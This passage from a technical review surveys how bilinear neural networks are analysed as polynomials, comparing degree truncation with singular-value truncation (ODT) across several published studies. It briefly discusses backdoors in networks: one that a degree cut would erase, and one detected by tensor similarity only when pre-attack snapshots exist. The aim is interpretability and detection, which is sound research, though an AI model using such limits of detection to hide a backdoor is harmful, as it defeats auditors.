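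There is some evidence that analysing a network's weights can estimate averages more accurately than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the expected output of a randomly initialised MLP (a network of plain stacked layers) under Gaussian inputs, without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in ARC's experiments. A trained stack may behave differently because its weights are not random. To assess a truncation this way, one would estimate the expected squared difference between the outputs of the original and truncated stacks. This squared difference is a polynomial of degree $2^{L+1}$ in the inputs.

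## Dropping high-degree terms instead of small singular values

ODT narrows a stack by removing directions, without changing the degree of its polynomial. Truncation by degree instead lowers the degree and keeps the directions. We compose the layers one at a time, write every hidden unit as a polynomial in the inputs, and discard all terms above a chosen degree $k$ after each step.

Take the stack from the section on coefficient growth, with $z_1=(x_1+1)(x_2+1)$, $z_2=x_1(x_1-x_2)$ and $y=z_1(z_2+2)$. Its first layer has no terms above degree 2, so a cut at $k=2$ only affects the second layer, where it leaves

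$$x_1^2+x_1x_2+2x_1+2x_2+2 .$$

At $x=(0.2,0.1)$ this gives 2.66 and the full stack gives 2.6664. At $x=(2,1)$ it gives 14 and the full stack gives 24.

Multiplying polynomials never lowers the degree of a term, so the terms we drop at an early layer could only have contributed to terms of degree above $k$ later. The remaining coefficients are therefore exactly those of the full polynomial, however deep the stack is, and the result is its Taylor polynomial of degree $k$ around $x=0$. Degree counts only the inputs, not the appended constant. In a stack without the constant, every term has degree $2^L$, so truncating at any lower degree removes the whole function.

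### What the cut costs

With $d$ inputs, each hidden unit needs $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients. The table gives the numbers for 256 inputs and 256 units per layer.

| Highest degree $k$ | Coefficients per output | One layer, single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,153 | 34 MB |
| 3 | $2.9\times10^6$ | 2.9 GB |
| 4 | $1.9\times10^8$ | 190 GB |
| 5 | $9.7\times10^9$ | 9.9 TB |

The table omits depth because a tenth layer needs no more memory than a third. But $k=4$, the degree two layers reach without truncation, already takes more than $10^8$ coefficients per output, and each further degree multiplies the count by about 50.

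### Two opposite cases

Some functions can be compressed by dropping small singular values but not by dropping high-degree terms. For example, a four-layer stack can compute $(w\cdot x)^{16}$ by taking $w\cdot x$ and squaring it four times. Every bond in its tree carries a single number, so the bond dimension is 1. But all its terms have degree 16, so truncating to any lower degree leaves zero.

The sum of squares $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ has degree 2, so truncating at degree $k=2$ keeps it exactly, with $d$ nonzero coefficients. Its interaction matrix is the identity, so the bond between the inputs and the layer has $d$ equal singular values and no small ones to drop. With 256 inputs, removing one direction gives a relative error of $1/16$, about 6%, and removing half of them gives 71%.

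### How much each degree contributes

Convy and Whaley (2022), in *Interaction decompositions for tensor network regression*, measured which case is closer to a trained model, using image classifiers built directly as tensor networks. Each pixel $x$ enters once, as the pair $(1,x)$, and a network of small cores supplies the weights. The network was either a tree with a separate core at every node or a ring, which is a chain with its ends joined. With 64 pixels, the output is a weighted sum over all $2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$ products of different pixels.

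Their interaction decomposition splits this output into one part for each degree. Every intermediate result gets an extra index that records degree. A pixel's pair has 1 in slot 0 and $x$ in slot 1. To combine two intermediate results, one multiplies slot $a$ of the first by slot $b$ of the second and adds the product to slot $a+b$. At the end, slot $j$ holds the exact contribution of the degree-$j$ terms to the output for that image. The decomposition multiplies the work by a factor between $j_{\max}$ and $j_{\max}^2$, where $j_{\max}$ is the highest degree kept.

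The same bookkeeping works for a bilinear stack. The matrices act on each slot separately, and the elementwise product combines slots. With $k=4$ and width 256, evaluating one input takes about a million multiplications per layer, five times as many as an ordinary forward pass. We can therefore evaluate the truncated polynomial at any input without storing its $10^8$ coefficients, and need to store them only if we want to read them.

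Convy and Whaley trained the tree with bond dimension 20 on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. They shrank the images in both datasets to 8 by 8 pixels. The table gives test accuracies for the tree, averaged over ten training runs, and for a regression that fits every coefficient freely.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, all 64 degrees | 98.5% | 83.4% |
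| The same tree, cut at degree 10 after training | 74% | 24% |
| Tree trained with terms up to degree 10 only | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| Tree trained with terms up to degree 2 only | 96.4% | 80.1% |
| Free coefficients up to degree 4 | 98.5% | 82.3% |

Low-degree terms are enough for these tasks, but the networks trained without a cut did not rely on them. On Fashion MNIST, the tree's accuracy kept rising until the sum included terms up to about degree 54. The typical contribution of a single degree was largest at around degree 20, where it reached somewhere between 100 and 10,000, although the final outputs had to be roughly between 0 and 1. These large contributions nearly cancel, and cutting off the sum partway through them destroys the cancellation.

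This happened with pixels between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A product of 20 such pixels is at most one millionth in magnitude, but there are $2\times10^{16}$ of these products. Nothing in the training favoured low degrees. The result may not carry over directly to a three-layer bilinear stack, which has degree at most 8 and reuses its cores. But it shows that dropping high-degree terms can ruin a network even when the function it computes has a good low-degree approximation.

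### Converting ordinary networks to polynomials

Networks with activation functions aren't polynomials, but polynomials can approximate them. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) replaces each activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero and then composes the layers. An expansion of order 3 in each of four hidden layers would give degree 81, so the method discards every term above a maximum degree after each layer, as above. The R package *nn2poly* (2024) implements it.

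The Taylor expansion adds an error that a bilinear stack doesn't have, and it is accurate only while the inputs to each activation function stay near zero. Morala and colleagues keep them near zero by constraining the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to 1 during training. If the network's inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and its activation is tanh, every unit then receives a number between $-1$ and 1. In a test on data from the polynomial $4x_1-3x_2x_3$, the converted polynomial closely matched a network trained with this constraint but not one trained without it. The constrained network learned more slowly.

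Morala and colleagues also converted a classifier that assigns patches of Colorado forest to seven types from 54 variables. Polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 have 55, 1,540 and 29,260 terms for each type. The degree-1 and degree-2 polynomials each chose the same type as the network for 99.3% of the test patches, and the degree-3 polynomial did so for 95.3%. Morala and colleagues attribute the drop to the Taylor error, which grows faster outside the accurate range at higher orders. This was also an easy test of dropping high-degree terms, because the network had learned little beyond the linear formula that matched it on 99.3% of patches.

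Instead of dropping high-degree terms, one can fit a new lower-degree polynomial to the original function. Take $u^4$ for a standard Gaussian input $u$. Dropping all terms above degree 2 leaves zero, but the quadratic with the smallest mean squared error is $6u^2-3$, which explains 75% of the variance. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive such best-fitting polynomials for networks with one hidden layer, assuming Gaussian inputs. On MNIST, quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The fits also predicted how the network would fail. Removing four directions from the images, chosen from the linear fit alone, reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%.

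The number of coefficients again limits this approach. Belrose and Rigg regard degree 2 as the highest that is feasible when the input has tens of thousands of entries. Even on MNIST, computing an exact quadratic fit to realistic inputs was impractical, so they started from the solution for standard Gaussian inputs and improved it by gradient descent. Their formulas cover a single hidden layer. One could refit after every layer of a stack, but the inputs to the second layer are no longer Gaussian, so the closed form would only be approximate.

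A degree limit can also save computation while a model is running. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes polynomials that monitor a language model's activations. One can evaluate their linear and quadratic terms and skip the cubic ones, but this loses some predictive power.

### Redwood Research's attempt

In about 2022, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research tried to split language models into terms of different order, but it never published the work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it from memory in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss, whereas much interpretability work is on behaviour chosen because it looks easy to explain.

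Greenblatt rewrote the models as a sum of first-order terms, which trace how individual words affect the prediction, plus second-order, third-order and higher terms. This worked better on custom "polynomial language models" than on the standard architecture of the time. The terms contained many small rules. For example, one rule increased a model's attention to a word if it was capitalised, and other terms subtracted part of the effect. He found no simple way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

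Greenblatt mainly doubts the approach itself, which he suspects doesn't match how the models work. The exponential growth in the number of terms also caused trouble. Fifth-order terms led to enormous tensor expressions, and he recalls that computing them might have been possible but that reducing the compute enough was tricky. If his suspicion is right, dropping high-degree terms would have made the calculation manageable but left the result unreadable, because the terms of order one to three were already a mess. Without published numbers, nobody else can check how much of the models' behaviour the low orders captured.

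### When a degree cut is safe

The degree-$j$ part of a polynomial scales with the $j$-th power of the input's size, so halving the input divides the quadratic part by 4 and the degree-8 part by 256. Rescaling the inputs moves these factors into the coefficients, so small inputs and quickly decaying coefficients are one condition on the product of the coefficients and the powers of the input's size. Truncating $(1+u)^{16}$ after degree 4 gives an error of 1.2% at $u=0.1$ and 96% at $u=1$.

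One can check the condition from the weights. If the Gram recursion for the tree norm starts from $\operatorname{diag}(1,t,\dots,t)$ instead of the identity, with the 1 for the constant, every leg that reads an actual input contributes a factor $t$. The squared norm becomes a polynomial in $t$, and its coefficient of $t^j$ is $\|T_j\|^2$, the squared tree norm of the degree-$j$ entries alone. For a three-layer stack, nine runs of the recursion at different values of $t$ determine all the coefficients. With $n=2^L$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

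$$\|f_j(x)\|\le\sqrt{\tbinom nj}\;\|T_j\|\;|x|^j$$

for the degree-$j$ part $f_j$, and adding this up over $j>k$ bounds the error of the cut. For $(1+u)^{16}$, the recursion squares $1+t$ four times, so $\|T_j\|^2=\binom{16}j$, and the bound is exact for positive $u$. In a wide network it can be as loose as the norm bounds in the previous section, and running the slot method on real inputs gives a more realistic estimate.

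The error also depends on where the expansion is centred. To expand around a typical input $a$, substitute $x=a+u$ and absorb $a$ into the weights that act on the constant. Around $u=1$, the degree-4 cut of $(1+u)^{16}$ has an error of only 0.07% at $u=1.1$. *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) computes a separate expansion around every training point of a classifier for a particle-physics task. The contributions of higher orders fell off near those points, but the network had trained for less than two passes through the data, and each expansion describes the network only near its own point.

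Increasing $k$ doesn't always reduce the error. At $u=1$, the polynomial $(1-u)^{16}$ is 0, but truncating it at degrees 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, $-15$, 105, $-455$ and 1,365. Contributions also don't always shrink as order increases. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses a different definition of order, reports that networks model low-order and high-order interactions far more strongly than those in between.

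The cut is most dangerous for rare conditions that depend on many inputs at once. Suppose a three-layer stack has a backdoor that computes $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$, where each input is 0 or 1, so it outputs 1 only when all eight are 1. A cut at any degree below 8 removes the backdoor, while a tree represents it exactly with bonds of dimension 8, 4, 2 and 1. A low cut is safer for a trained stack with nearly linear early layers, like the one in the next section, because the stack's effective degree is far below $2^L$.

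### Using both cuts

The simplest way to combine the two truncations is to reduce the input dimension first. If only 20 directions of a 256-dimensional input matter, a degree-4 polynomial in those directions has 10,626 coefficients per output instead of $1.9\times10^8$. This reduction has to keep the constant as a separate direction, because mixing it with the inputs would mix terms of different degrees.

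We can also drop high-degree terms without writing out any coefficients. Placing the $k+1$ slots of every unit side by side turns the truncated polynomial into another bilinear stack, of width at most $(k+1)h$, or 1,280 for $k=4$ and $h=256$. ODT can then remove the weak directions. The order of the two steps can matter. For example, let $y=x_1^2+5x_2^4$, with inputs no larger than 0.1. The quartic term has the larger coefficient, so if ODT may keep only two directions between the layers, it keeps $x_2^2$ and loses the quadratic term, which is 95% of the output at $x=(0.1,0.1)$. Cutting at degree 2 before running ODT loses only the quartic term, which is the other 5%. Rescaling the inputs before running ODT would also fix this.

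Convy and Whaley's degree-limited classifiers make both cuts from the start, since their bond dimension is also fixed. Their tree with terms up to degree 8 reached 83.4% on Fashion MNIST with 250,560 parameters, compared with 82.3% for the free regression up to degree 4, which has 679,121. The tree has fewer parameters but doesn't train faster. An epoch took 18 seconds, compared with 3 for the tree without a degree limit.

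For a function such as $(w\cdot x)^{16}+x_1^2+\dots+x_{256}^2$, neither dropping high-degree terms nor dropping small singular values works alone. Adding a slot for everything above degree $k$ separates the two parts exactly. We can then store the quadratic part as 33,153 coefficients and the remainder as a tree with bond dimension 1.

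## How deep the published analyses have gone

The deepest bilinear stack that anyone appears to have decomposed as a whole from its weights has three layers. Dooms and colleagues trained it in 2025 to test ODT, and it remains the main evidence that a trained stack has many weak directions to remove. In 2026 Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used tensor similarity to compare networks of one and two layers. Other researchers have trained bilinear models with dozens of layers, but nobody seems to have applied either method to them.

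### Three layers on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues used SVHN, about 600,000 photographs of digits cropped from house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale, added Gaussian noise and trained for 20 passes through the data. The network has an embedding that maps the pixels to 256 numbers, three bilinear layers with the appended constant, and an unembedding that produces ten scores. They also trained stacks of other depths, and ReLU networks for comparison. The table gives the test accuracies.

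| Layers | Bilinear stack | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The bilinear stacks trail the ReLU networks by 1.5 to 2.2 points of accuracy at every depth. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks benefit from longer training while bilinear ones sometimes do not, so the gap could widen when data are scarce. Depth helped only a little, and the gain from a second layer is barely measurable, since chance alone shifts accuracy by about 0.2 points with 26,000 test images.

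They then ran ODT on the three-layer stack and removed the weakest bond directions. Removing about 70% of the directions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. If the cuts are spread evenly across the bonds, removing 90% leaves 26 of 256 directions at each. A symmetrised core of that size has 9,126 distinct entries, while each original layer has 196,608 weights. The explicit polynomial also becomes small enough to store. A polynomial of degree 8 in 26 variables has 13.9 million coefficients, so the polynomials for all ten digits take about 560 megabytes. Before truncation, the polynomial for each digit had $5.3\times10^{14}$ coefficients.

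Some of this saving would occur in any classifier of this shape, trained or random. The top bond feeds only ten outputs, so its cut has at most ten nonzero singular values, and 246 of its 256 directions can be removed without any error. Those are 24% of the directions across the four bonds, so only the rest of the 70% is a finding about training.

The loss stayed flat for most of the truncation, dipped after about 90% of the directions were gone, and then rose sharply. Dooms and colleagues say they are uncertain why, but suggest that the network may consist of a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail disrupts the model and removing all of it helps. A simpler explanation is that truncation shrinks the output scores. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so smaller scores can lower the loss without changing any predictions.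 Dividing the original network's scores by a single fitted constant would show how much of the dip this accounts for.

### Effective dimensions

The strongest result concerns the spectra. Dooms and colleagues computed an effective dimension for each bond, once with an SVD of each core on its own and once with ODT, which accounts for the whole stack. Bond 0 lies above the embedding and bond 3 below the unembedding.

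| Bond | ODT | SVD of each core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 165.9 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 229.2 |

In the global cut, the singular values drop towards zero immediately. The individual cores have long tails of singular values and look almost incompressible, so someone who compressed this network layer by layer would conclude that it needs most of its width.

The effective dimensions from ODT are somewhat too low because the constant input takes up a large share of the weight at the lower bonds. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues get about 14 "for all layers", which can only refer to bonds 0 to 2, since bond 3 has at most ten directions. They suggest that 14 reflects the intrinsic dimension of the dataset, but they did not test this on other data. The figure is still far below the 83 to 166 that the layerwise method gives for the same three bonds.

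The training settings may also have helped. Dooms and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a strong weight decay of 1.0. Under the usual convention, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay, so over the run's roughly 5,900 steps, a weight that receives no gradient falls to about 5% of its starting value. Directions that training never used would therefore nearly vanish from the weights. The same architecture with weak decay might have much longer tails, but the paper does not include that comparison.

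### A network that is close to linear

In the first two of the stack's three layers, entries that pair a feature with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices. Such an entry contributes a linear term like $1\cdot x_1$, so these layers mostly form weighted sums, and only the third does much multiplying of features with each other. The polynomial could have degree 8, but the network mostly uses degree 2.

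The effective dimensions fit this picture. If a layer only multiplies features by the constant, then in isometric form each of its outputs passes half of its weight to the constant and half to the feature. Suppose both layers below bond 2 work this way, and bond 2 has 13.3 directions of equal weight, one of them the constant. The constant's share then rises to 54% at bond 1 and 77% at bond 0, and the formula $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ gives effective dimensions of 3.3 and 1.7. The measured ones are 3.3 and 2.1. Equal weights are a simplification, but the agreement suggests that the second layer is very nearly linear and the first slightly less so. The paper's rule of thumb, that an effective dimension below 2 means a fully linear model, doesn't work at every bond, because with ten digits to tell apart, a linear layer can leave the effective dimension at bond 1 well above 2.

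The remaining 10% is not negligible. If the 90% refers to the squared norm, which the paper doesn't specify, the true interactions have a norm equal to 32% of the total norm.

The task probably explains much of this. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. Reversing an image's contrast around its average brightness flips the sign of a linear score but leaves a quadratic one unchanged. A linear model reaches only 23% accuracy on SVHN, barely above the roughly 20% from always guessing the most common digit, while a single bilinear layer reaches 83.8%. One multiplication is most of what the dataset requires, and it is roughly what the three-layer stack learned to compute.

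The network's near-linearity also made it interpretable. For each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvectors of the top layer and traced them back to pixels through the linear part of the lower layers. The first positive eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the next like its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tended to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as the line that closes the top of a 5 and makes it a 9. For one test image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3.

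If the lower layers multiplied features strongly, a direction at the top layer would be a quadratic or quartic function of the pixels, and no single image could represent it. ODT's algebra would still be exact for such a network, but the experiment leaves open whether the bonds would be narrow and whether anyone could interpret what remained. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to involve multilayer interactions that are harder to interpret.

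### Tensor similarity at one and two layers

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on SVHN, with an embedding of width 128, one bilinear layer of 256 products, and no biases or normalisation. They began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time. After a control stage on all ten digits, they removed 9 from the training data so that the network would forget it, and then added it back.

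Checkpoints from all the training stages fell into two clear groups when compared by the part of their weights behind the output for 9. Those trained without 9, including those from the forgetting stage, resembled one another and had almost no similarity to those trained with it. Comparing the outputs or taking the cosine between the flattened weight matrices gave much weaker signals. With a single layer, the similarity depends only on the function the model computes, so this is a solid result for a small model.

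In the backdoor experiment from the first section, which used the same architecture, the plain cosine between weight matrices also weakly detected the attack, with a separation score of 0.15 against 0.24 for tensor similarity. Both scores require snapshots from before the attack, which an auditor who receives only the finished model doesn't have. A further test on the forgetting experiment loosens this requirement. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, took the difference between its weight tensors before and after it learned 9, and measured how similar the first network was to that difference. The similarity fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered afterwards. To build a comparable difference for a backdoor, however, an auditor would need some idea of what the backdoor does.

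The modular addition experiment also has one bilinear layer. The network has to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It learned its training examples almost immediately and much later jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, a delay known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints form three blocks, which match the initial network, the memorising one and the final one. The blocks also show that the weights kept changing after the jump in accuracy. The final network uses a few Fourier frequencies (waves of particular periods), which settled only near the end of training.

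The deepest model in the paper is an attention-only transformer with two bilinear attention layers. It has 2.9 million parameters, of which 2.1 million are in the embedding and unembedding. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens of text, which took five hours on one GPU, and saved 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity divided the training run into blocks with sharp boundaries. The three other measures, two based on outputs or activations on real text and one on Gaussian inputs, mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

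The two-layer results are harder to interpret than the one-layer results, because nobody knows which changes the measures should have detected. The model's predictions of common word sequences kept changing through most of training, so there were changes to detect. But with two layers, the score can also change when a product moves from one layer to the other while the function stays the same, and the sharp boundaries could partly reflect such moves. The paper says its experiments demonstrate the detection of changes more thoroughly than their attribution to the components that cause them.

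### Deep models that nobody has decomposed

The table sets these networks beside one of the image models from *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*. The degrees are upper limits.

| Network | Depth | Degree | Analysis of the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number classifier, 2025 | 3 bilinear layers | 8 | ODT |
| House-number classifier, 2026 | 1 bilinear layer | 2 | Tensor similarity |
| Modular addition | 1 bilinear layer | 2 | Tensor similarity |
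| Attention-only language model | 2 attention layers | 25 | Tensor similarity |
| Small Deep Tree Tensor Network | 44 blocks | $1.8\times10^{13}$ | None |

Without layer normalisation, Nie's 44-block model remains a polynomial, and this version reached 77.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes. This matches the figure Nie gives for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with twice as many parameters. Depth matters much more here than on house numbers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, going from 8 blocks to 32 at the same width raised accuracy from 79.2% to 87.2%. Some of that gain may come from the convolutions in each block, which combine only neighbouring positions, so distant parts of an image need several blocks to interact. Still, there is no reason to assume that such a network is as close to linear as the three-layer stack.

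Running ODT on it would be difficult. Nie unfolds each block by flattening the whole feature map into one vector, so a bond has one value for every combination of position and channel. A map of 14 by 14 positions with 192 channels has 37,632 values, and an explicit core would have $5\times10^{13}$ entries, or about 200 terabytes in single precision. The Gram recursion needs only the weight matrices, and its largest intermediate matrix would take about 100 gigabytes, which a large server can hold, so the tree norm could be computed. The error guarantee for a truncation would be impractical, because forty-four blocks unfold into about $3.5\times10^{13}$ bond copies. A 1% guarantee would then limit the share discarded at each bond to $3\times10^{-18}$, which is below the rounding error of double precision. A truncation might still work well, but one would have to run the smaller network to find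 out.

A member of the tensor similarity team has also trained four language models well beyond the analysed sizes, with about 500 million parameters each, swapping in bilinear layers, bilinear attention or both. Bilinear layers alone made almost no difference, and the fully bilinear version needed about 4% more batches of text to reach the same loss. At a smaller size the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because the training recipe had been tuned for ordinary attention. These models normalise their activations, so they are not exact polynomials.

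Recent work on large models has instead used a single quadratic layer as a probe. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) fit one to the activations of Qwen 3.5, a language model from Alibaba. The layer learns to reconstruct all products of pairs of activations from a limited set of quadratic features. One feature they picked out responds to years, and another to words connected with the United States. The layer's weights give the geometry of each feature exactly, but the features are learned from data, and the language model itself is not analysed.

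In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues found only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse the multilinear structure in language models rather than using tensor notation to describe it. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a decomposition of a whole bilinear stack deeper than three layers.

### Normalisation

Deep stacks of bilinear layers are hard to train without some control of scale. If every term has degree $2^L$, doubling the input multiplies the output by 256 with three layers, and by $2^{1024}$ with ten, which is more than double precision can represent. Most networks control scale with layer normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its own size. Computing that size requires a square root, so the output is no longer a polynomial and the tree of cores no longer describes the network.

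Dooms and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by an average size, computed over a batch of images. After training, the average is fixed and they multiply it into a neighbouring weight matrix, so the network they analyse is exactly the one they trained. Nie's polynomial models use ordinary batch normalisation and absorb it into the weights in the same way. But a fixed average does not protect against a single unusually large input. In a three-layer stack whose terms all have degree 8, an input twice the average size still gives an output 256 times as large, and each further layer squares that factor.

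Nie's experiments show what giving up layer normalisation costs. After 300 passes through ImageNet, the 44-block model reached 79.4% with it and 77.2% without. After 90 passes the gap was 5.6 points, so much of the benefit is faster training. On the 100-class subset the gains were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 points for the three model sizes. (The paper prints the first as 1.8, but its own accuracies, 85.6% and 86.4%, differ by 0.8.)

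Dividing activations by their size doesn't change the predicted class if the stack has no constant input and no shortcuts. In such a stack, dividing a layer's whole input by a positive number only divides the final output by some positive number, so the scores keep their order. But if a layer computes something like $z^2+z$, the division gives $z^2/s^2+z/s$, and the balance between the two terms depends on the size $s$ of that particular input. Useful stacks need terms of different degree, so the division can change their predictions.

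As a compromise, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise their language model only once, just before the unembedding, dividing all positions by a single number computed from the first token's activations. In a model that reads left to right, this number depends only on the first token. For a fixed first token, the scores are therefore a polynomial in the remaining tokens, up to a constant factor. Their classifier has no normalisation at all. Neither approach has been tried in a published analysis of a model with many layers.

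### Shortcuts and attention

The algorithms still apply when a residual connection is folded into the core, as in the section on bond dimension. Folding it in adds one product $1\cdot x_i$ to the factored form for each of the $h$ values, so a layer with 256 products at width 256 grows to 512.

The shortcut does change what the results mean. Take a single number and a layer that replaces $z$ by $z+0.1z^2$. Two such layers give

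$$z+0.2z^2+0.02z^3+0.001z^4 .$$

The degree is 4, but for moderate $z$ the low-degree terms dominate. In the cores, the shortcuts appear as large interactions with the constant. A residual network can therefore have most of its norm in constant interactions, as the house-number stack does, simply because it has shortcuts. To judge how much such a network multiplies, one would first have to separate the shortcut from the learned weights.

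Bilinear attention raises the degree much faster, multiplying it by 5 at each layer. A block that combines bilinear attention with a bilinear layer multiplies it by 10, so six blocks reach degree one million. The core of an attention layer has five input legs and one output leg, so at width 256 it has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries even for a single pair of tokens. An RQ decomposition of the explicit core is therefore impossible, so any calculation has to use the separate weight matrices.

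Two of the five legs read the token that receives information and three read the token that sends it, so their Gram matrices generally differ, while ODT relies on all copies of a bond having the same Gram matrix. Adding up the five Gram matrices and keeping the strongest directions of the sum still gives a shared projector, and the discarded weights still bound the squared error. But the number of copies grows quickly with depth. Ten attention layers unfold into about 12 million bond copies, compared with 2,047 for ten bilinear layers.

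All of this assumes that the network is a tree. For text, that requires bonds as wide as the number of tokens times the model width, which is 512 × 256 = 131,072 for the attention-only model. Narrower bonds bring back the loops described earlier, which ODT cannot handle. There appears to be no published ODT decomposition of a trained bilinear transformer, even one with two layers.
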